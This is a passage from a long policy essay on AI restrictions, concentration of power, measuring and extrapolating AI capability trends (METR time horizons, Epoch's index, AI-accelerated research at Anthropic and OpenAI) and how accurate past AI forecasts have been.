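These measures address different ways to get the same capability. Chip controls make it harder for a terrorist group to train or run its own model, information security keeps it from stealing one, and safeguards limit what it can do as a paying customer. None of these measures has to slow a leading American company.

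The restrictions become less effective over time. As matching a given level of ability gets cheaper, chip controls have to cover more buyers. A foreign developer can also bypass an American company's security and safeguards by publishing the weights of an equally capable model, as Zhipu AI largely did with GLM-5.3. Information security stays useful for longer, because a country that slows down gains little if a rival can steal its best model.

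Critics of long-term restriction, including Toner, accept short delays that help defenders. But a company that delays a release can lose ground to its competitors. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June 2026. Few companies are likely to delay voluntarily if their competitors don't have to.

### Who would hold the power

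Slowing and restricting AI can both concentrate power. If only a few companies or agencies are allowed to use the best models, they gain an advantage over everyone else, and a government that can block a model could use that power against a company it dislikes. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for deciding when to block a model. Lifland expects these judgements to be contested under any procedure, but would still rather give the government this power than let companies judge their own risks.

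The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power applies equally to every frontier company, so officials couldn't easily use it to punish one of them. Risk assessments leave much more room for abuse. But because a computing limit treats every company the same, it could slow a careful company as much as a reckless one.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing outweigh these dangers. They want the government to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one yet. It would gather more information about automated AI research, develop ways to verify agreements and set thresholds at which that research becomes too risky. If the research crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing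 AI. They favour measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never materialise.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that this kind of caution gets the priorities wrong, because regulating too little could do vastly more harm than regulating too much. She adds that if society did stop AI development, it would be unlikely to abandon such a valuable technology forever. Her argument is convincing for anyone who sees a substantial chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny will give more weight to the harm from delay, including lost lives. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

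Four questions divide the positions on how to prepare:

- How predictable is the speed of AI progress? MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may soon compress a century of change into a decade, and Amodei says the acceleration has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each stage to last long enough for people to revise their plans.
- Can anyone foresee the surprises? The less they can, the more a society has to rely on stronger institutions or a general slowdown instead of specific defences.
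- How fast does society adapt? If hospitals, companies and governments can be ready within months, a short delay may be enough. If they need years, they will remain exposed unless AI develops or spreads much more slowly.
- How much proof should governments have before they act? Grace would accept the cost of stopping too much, while Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger justification for extraordinary measures.

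## How far trends can predict the speed of progress

People who disagree about how fast AI will advance often look at the same charts. To forecast from a chart, someone chooses a measure of ability, fits a curve to past results, extends the curve to a future date, and works out what the predicted value would mean outside the test. Two of the most widely used measures are METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

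### Measuring ability in human hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this is measured. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A model then attempts each task six times. METR plots the model's success against task length and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which falls from near 100% for short tasks towards zero for long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

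GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so this figure doesn't measure how long GPT-5 worked. Its success rate also varied among tasks of about that length. It always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The figures below are METR's estimates. The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's page, and the rest come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column gives METR's 95% confidence interval, a range meant to allow for chance in the results.

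| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, which is about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but it has doubled about every four months across more recent models.

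### What a doubling time implies

When something keeps doubling at a fixed interval, it grows exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

Here H₀ is the horizon today, t is the number of months ahead, and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take one eight-hour working day. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon doubles six times in 24 months and grows 64-fold, to 64 working days. With a doubling time of seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times and grows 11-fold, to about 11 working days. Both forecasts use METR's data, but under the first a model could take on a three-month project, and under the second a two-week one.

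An error in the doubling time matters much more than an error in today's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with a four-month doubling time, that would shift a forecast by only about five months. A forecaster who uses a doubling time of seven months instead of four would expect the 64-day task 18 months too late (after 42 months instead of 24).

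The doubling time could also be biased if METR's most skilled professionals did the hardest tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch AI index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve that links a model's index score to its expected result. Researchers can then compare models released years apart, even if the newer ones get nearly everything right on the tests that older models took.

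According to Globaia, the record has risen from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174. Individual scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. The record has lately grown by about 14 points a year, so this range equals about six months of progress.

The index points have no meaning of their own. A forecaster can extend the line by 14 points and use the curves to predict benchmark results, but must still work out what those results would mean for a hospital or a software company. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

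### When the tests run out

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its tests include enough tasks that the model fails. By spring 2026 they barely had enough. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

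With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, while its estimates for older models changed less. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 was therefore hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly better than its predecessors, but METR's range for its time horizon ran from less than half the central estimate to more than five times that estimate.

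In November, METR published a new set of tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse when a task calls for judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

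### Clean tests and messy work

Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. This is easiest when a computer can check the answers, as it could for METR's original tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other ways in which METR itself says its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks don't involve working or competing with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

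OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes it possible to compare the trend with real work. It reports how often agents complete research tasks inside the company without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These results fall far short of METR's trend. Starting from Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours, a four-month doubling time gives about 45 hours by October, yet OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. Some of the gap probably arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than a colleague who already knows the code.

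The rate of improvement looks much closer to METR's. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so the horizon doubled about every five months. This is a rough calculation from very little data, and OpenAI's staff may have given agents harder work as the models improved. It still suggests that METR's trend can roughly match the rate of improvement while greatly overstating what agents can do in an actual job.

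In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's trend also gets the rate of progress wrong. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. This matters for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because they can't rely on one that fails half the time. It matters less for misuse, since a criminal can often retry an attack and needs it to work only once.

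### Budgets and uneven abilities

A score also depends on how people run the model and how much they spend. Changing only the memory settings raised one model's ARC-AGI-3 score from 7.8% to 38.3%. METR tries to set up each model well and checks for cheating, but it limits how long the model can run and how much text it can produce.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to include cost. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already worked on this problem for almost two years, and METR estimated that they now spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The best two models gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR then looked for the budget at which a person and a model would achieve the same gain. This ranged from $0 to $3,300, and models were better value only below it. These figures are very uncertain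 because the estimate of human costs relied partly on interviews with two contributors.

AI companies spend more on agents than most customers can. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the company's public prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. A forecast based on cheap test runs may therefore underestimate what a rich company or government can already do with AI.

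A single trend also hides how uneven AI's abilities are. Models match experts on some tasks and fail at others that most people find simple, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to measure this "jaggedness" directly. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to customers. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A hospital therefore can't use a trend in software engineering to estimate when AI will handle its paperwork.

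### When the slope changes

An exponential curve fits METR's data for 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. But the growth rate changed within that period. Epoch AI examined four measures of ability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. Growth in its own index became 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster that October. These increases came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

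A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in Epoch AI's index would have expected a gain of about 15 points over the next two years, but the actual gain was roughly 28. Nothing in the earlier scores indicated that progress would speed up.

It can also take months to tell a new trend from a single unusual model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview soon after Claude Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to say whether progress was accelerating, because Mythos was one data point and Anthropic might have used an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't sustain.

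Companies' unreleased models make a new trend even harder to see from outside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it hadn't released by early November. Mowshowitz writes that the internal models rule out the idea that Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at the old rate, which someone could still argue from public models alone. A public chart can miss an acceleration already under way until a company releases such models or lets an outsider study them.

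### Computing power

Forecasters can also look at the inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI tracks computing power because developers need it to train large models and to run the experiments that improve them, and because data centre construction gives an early sign of future growth.

According to Globaia, computing power for AI grows fivefold each year. A company can make its training runs grow faster than that by giving them a larger share of its chips, but only until they use all of them. Suppose a company uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run, and makes that run ten times larger every year while its total computing power grows fivefold. The share doubles each year, so the run uses all the company's chips in a little over three years. After that, training runs can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power.

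Electricity shortages could slow progress sooner, because companies can't use new chips until they have power for them. Computing power for experiments could also limit progress if AI agents propose ideas faster than a company's chips can test them.

AI that helps with research could instead make progress faster than an exponential trend predicts. Such a trend assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time gets shorter if each model helps developers build the next one sooner.

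### How much AI speeds up AI research

People have tried to measure this effect in several ways, and the results range from less than 2 to 12. The table gives the figures for 2026.

| What it measures | Increase |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity with its best internal model, October | about 12 times |
| Code per Anthropic developer, second quarter | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their output with Mythos Preview, March | 4 times (median) |
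| Value of work in a METR survey, March | 2 times |
| Rate of improvement of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times |

The largest figures are the least reliable. METR treated the 12-fold estimate as very weak evidence because it came from informal polls on the company's chat system. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that more code may not produce a proportional increase in research, because the rest of a researcher's work doesn't speed up along with the coding.

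In its May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

It has become difficult to measure directly how much AI helps people with their work. METR (2026) compared developers' work with and without AI, but probably underestimated the benefit, because some of the keenest AI users didn't take part and participants left out tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR expects this problem to get worse as models improve.

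The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which METR reached after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the increase was 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

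If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR itself gives two reasons to treat the result cautiously, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the argument. Anthropic says it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought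 Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration.

OpenAI's figures don't show a similar jump. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, though the comparison is loose because the periods and versions of the index differ. OpenAI's researchers also say that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. They nevertheless value the agents highly. When the researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

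Overall, this is good evidence that AI now noticeably speeds up AI research in at least one leading company, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up will keep growing. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

### One year and five years

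The next table shows how many times longer the time horizon would become under four assumptions. In two of them, the first doubling takes about four months, and each later doubling takes 10% more time than the one before in one case and 10% less in the other.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 times | 11 times | 380 times |
| 4 months, then 10% longer each time | 7 times | 31 times | 780 times |
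| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 33,000 times |
| 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | 10 times | 415 times | no finite answer |

The three versions that start with a four-month doubling time give similar results after one year, so a planner can use the recent trend without deciding whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Even the old trend, with a doubling time of seven months, implies that models will handle tasks about three times as long in a year. A school or regulator writing rules for next year should therefore expect models to be clearly better at tasks with checkable answers. The trend is a much less reliable guide to how well they will do work that needs judgement, or how often people will be able to leave them unsupervised.

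After five years, the task length grows from one day to about a year and a half under the slowest assumption, and to about 130 years under a constant four-month doubling time. In the last row, the doubling times become so short that the formula reaches infinity after 40 months. Chips, electricity or experiments would limit real AI first, but METR's data isn't enough to predict when.

Small differences in the first year's results therefore can't tell us what will happen in the fifth. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on the doubling time staying short or continuing to shrink, and on faster AI research speeding up other fields as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with any row of the table, because they expect organisations to take much longer to use new abilities than developers take to create them. A five-year trend can help a government decide which possibilities to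 prepare for, but it can't predict when a dangerous ability will arrive precisely enough to justify delaying preparations.

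## How accurate forecasters have been

Many forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Some of the same people, and some of the best informed, also expected it to save more time at work or need less supervision than it did.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The institute encouraged them to explain their reasoning in ways that would improve other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

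The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with events for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. On AI, participants had predicted the best scores on three benchmarks by June 2025 and the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They spread their probabilities over the possible answers, so the institute could see how likely they had thought the actual result was.

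| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Results given a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven, so a single one doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. But all four scores were higher, or were reached sooner, than most participants expected. The same improvements in language models contributed to all four, so this is closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones.

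The participants expected too much of green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they did no better than two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. For a year or two ahead, a government therefore loses little accuracy by starting from the trend and asking experts mainly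 what might disrupt it.

The tournament is much less helpful for judging forecasts of the distant future. Participants who did well on the short-term questions shared no consistent view of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so their record doesn't show whose long-term estimates to trust. The next questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

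### Forecasts for the end of 2025

People who followed AI closely made more accurate forecasts a few years later. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of whom it reached through its newsletter and social media, to forecast where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

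| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
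| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(The later values include o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.)

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks, too high on one and much too low on cybersecurity. They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory, expecting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. The survey listed an outdated starting figure for revenue, but that explains only part of the error. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion.

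They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did so. Most of the biology specialists that the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed didn't expect AI to cross one critical threshold in biology before 2030, but the institute reported in July 2025 that AI had already crossed it. These errors are more worrying than a wrong guess about revenue, because an adaptation buffer matters most for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

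Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own forecasts as well as other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most people on the same panel expected. AI had reached 94% by September. He gives two reasons for his mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also thought of scores as rising by a fixed number of points, although going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

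### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasters made their largest error on unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of those seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast.

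By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Other forecasters had been less wrong. In 2025, experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the prize problems, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

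How someone words a question can move the answer by years. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), from a public forecasting site, had a median of December 2035. It counts only an AI system "operating independently", and only once a peer-reviewed journal has published the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a human co-author, and journals can take years over a long proof. A forecaster who had foreseen everything that happened in 2026 could therefore still have given Metaculus a later date. (Only 17 people had answered, so the median is weak evidence in any case.)

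Specialists who have seen the same results disagree about what comes next. The most famous open question in theoretical computer science, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, who both work in this field, believe the answer is no, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. On 25 November, after AI had produced a series of results in the field, Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), sees no good approach and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

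Aaronson seems to give more weight to how fast AI has been solving problems, and Fortnow to the lack of a promising route to this one. "Not in my lifetime" looks risky because researchers had said much the same about other problems that AI solved in 2026. But those successes don't show how hard the remaining problems are. Aaronson's "not far" has no date, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

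Forecasters have also overestimated AI's usefulness at work. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and the economists and machine learning researchers METR consulted expected an even larger reduction. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

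The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown might have been slight. The more useful finding is that these people mistook a slowdown for a speedup even though they had just done the work. That is a good reason to distrust the large gains that AI companies' staff report in informal polls.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks.

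| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned for the second | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer results rules out that AI made no difference, but METR's trial probably underestimated the benefit because some developers and tasks were missing from it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial, and one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. The 2025 finding that AI slowed developers down is therefore out of date, though no equally good measurement has replaced it.

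### How the AI 2027 scenario has fared

The most detailed forecast that people can check is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on 3 April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might fully automate coding early in 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. This is consistent because someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and all the years after 2030 a combined 55% considers 2027 the most likely year but still thinks the event will probably happen after 2030.

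In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers with actual events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication, would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and arrive in late 2027.

The average combines overestimates and underestimates. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and giving every prediction equal weight raises the overall pace from 65% to 75%.

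By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Some of this rise may come from a change in method, because the group had dropped its old benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench. Its worst numerical miss was public attention to AI, which hadn't risen on the survey it had chosen as a measure. It had also expected China to merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, which hadn't happened. After METR's programmer trial, the group concluded that AI had helped programmers less in early 2025 than it had assumed. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained to a reader that the scenario had therefore started from too high a figure, which made later progress look slower in the grading than it was.

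The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn and probably overestimated how well AI would work without supervision. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. But at the scenario's pace, models would complete 80% of software tasks lasting about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and in October OpenAI's agents were still failing most research tasks of four to eight hours. Customers evidently pay a lot for AI that still needs supervision.

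Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group has changed its dates more than once. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo now expected the crucial steps around 2030, and that the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034. The group moved its dates earlier again during 2026, most recently after METR's report on Anthropic. It now thinks AI will probably be able to automate AI research fully in 2027. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but puts the chance only a little below 50%. It is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but a government that had tied its plans to the group's central date would have had to rewrite them twice in a year.

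### Why current forecasts are decades apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The definition requires AI to beat those professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, in every sector, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI system that automated AI research but couldn't do one kind of legal work would not meet it. The AI Futures Project's milestone is much narrower, and its forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Anthropic's training delay or future regulation could therefore make the project's predicted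 dates wrong, even if its reasoning is sound.

The panel's dates are also conditional on such AI existing before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The median date under that condition is 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), or around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

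Even wordings that seem equivalent can produce very different dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The dates also depend partly on the analysts' judgement. Each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

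Even the people who write a question can misinterpret the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel what share of members would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. Someone who was certain of moderate progress but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid would have answered 20% for "rapid". The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

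Wording can't explain a gap between two groups who answer the same question. In August 2026, Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. (These are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them could still say that they expected it.)

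Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, and disagreed mostly about how fast it would improve. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But around 90% of the staff expected AI to be able to do this by the end of 2027, compared with 38% of the public. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* suggests some reasons for the difference, including that the staff can spend more on AI and often try models before their release. Experience with AI seems to matter. Among Americans who regularly used AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, twice the share among those who had never used it. Among Anthropic's staff the figure was 96%, so ordinary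 AI use accounts for only part of the difference.

Some evidence suggests that the institute's panel expects progress to be too slow. In spring 2026 its experts predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts also thought the horizon would not reach eight hours until 2030. Even at METR's older doubling time of seven months, it would grow from 3.1 to eight hours in less than ten months. This is a good reason to expect the panel's near-term dates to prove too late, but a weaker reason to reject 2050, because longer software tasks are only a small part of doing every office job.

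### Who answers, and what they gain

Anthropic sells AI, and its value depends on what investors expect AI to do, so its staff have reasons to be optimistic that are unrelated to the evidence. The staff who answered the poll may also not be typical of the company. In May, Clark said it had about 4,000 people, which suggests that at most a third of them responded.

AI company leaders have often predicted advances too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists prominent predictions, and by September, four of the five with a result had failed. Among them were two predictions for the end of 2025: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code. However, five is a small sample, and the site picks the most publicized predictions. Todd found that when the leaders said something would happen in six months,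 it usually happened in six to 18, but that they were still more accurate than most independent experts over the past year and a half.

Superforecasters have less to gain from hype, but their skill may not carry over to AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they earned that name mainly by predicting geopolitical events, and research has found that their accuracy in that field lasts for years. Forecasting slow-moving politics may have taught them to expect little change, which would fit their low estimates for AI in 2022.

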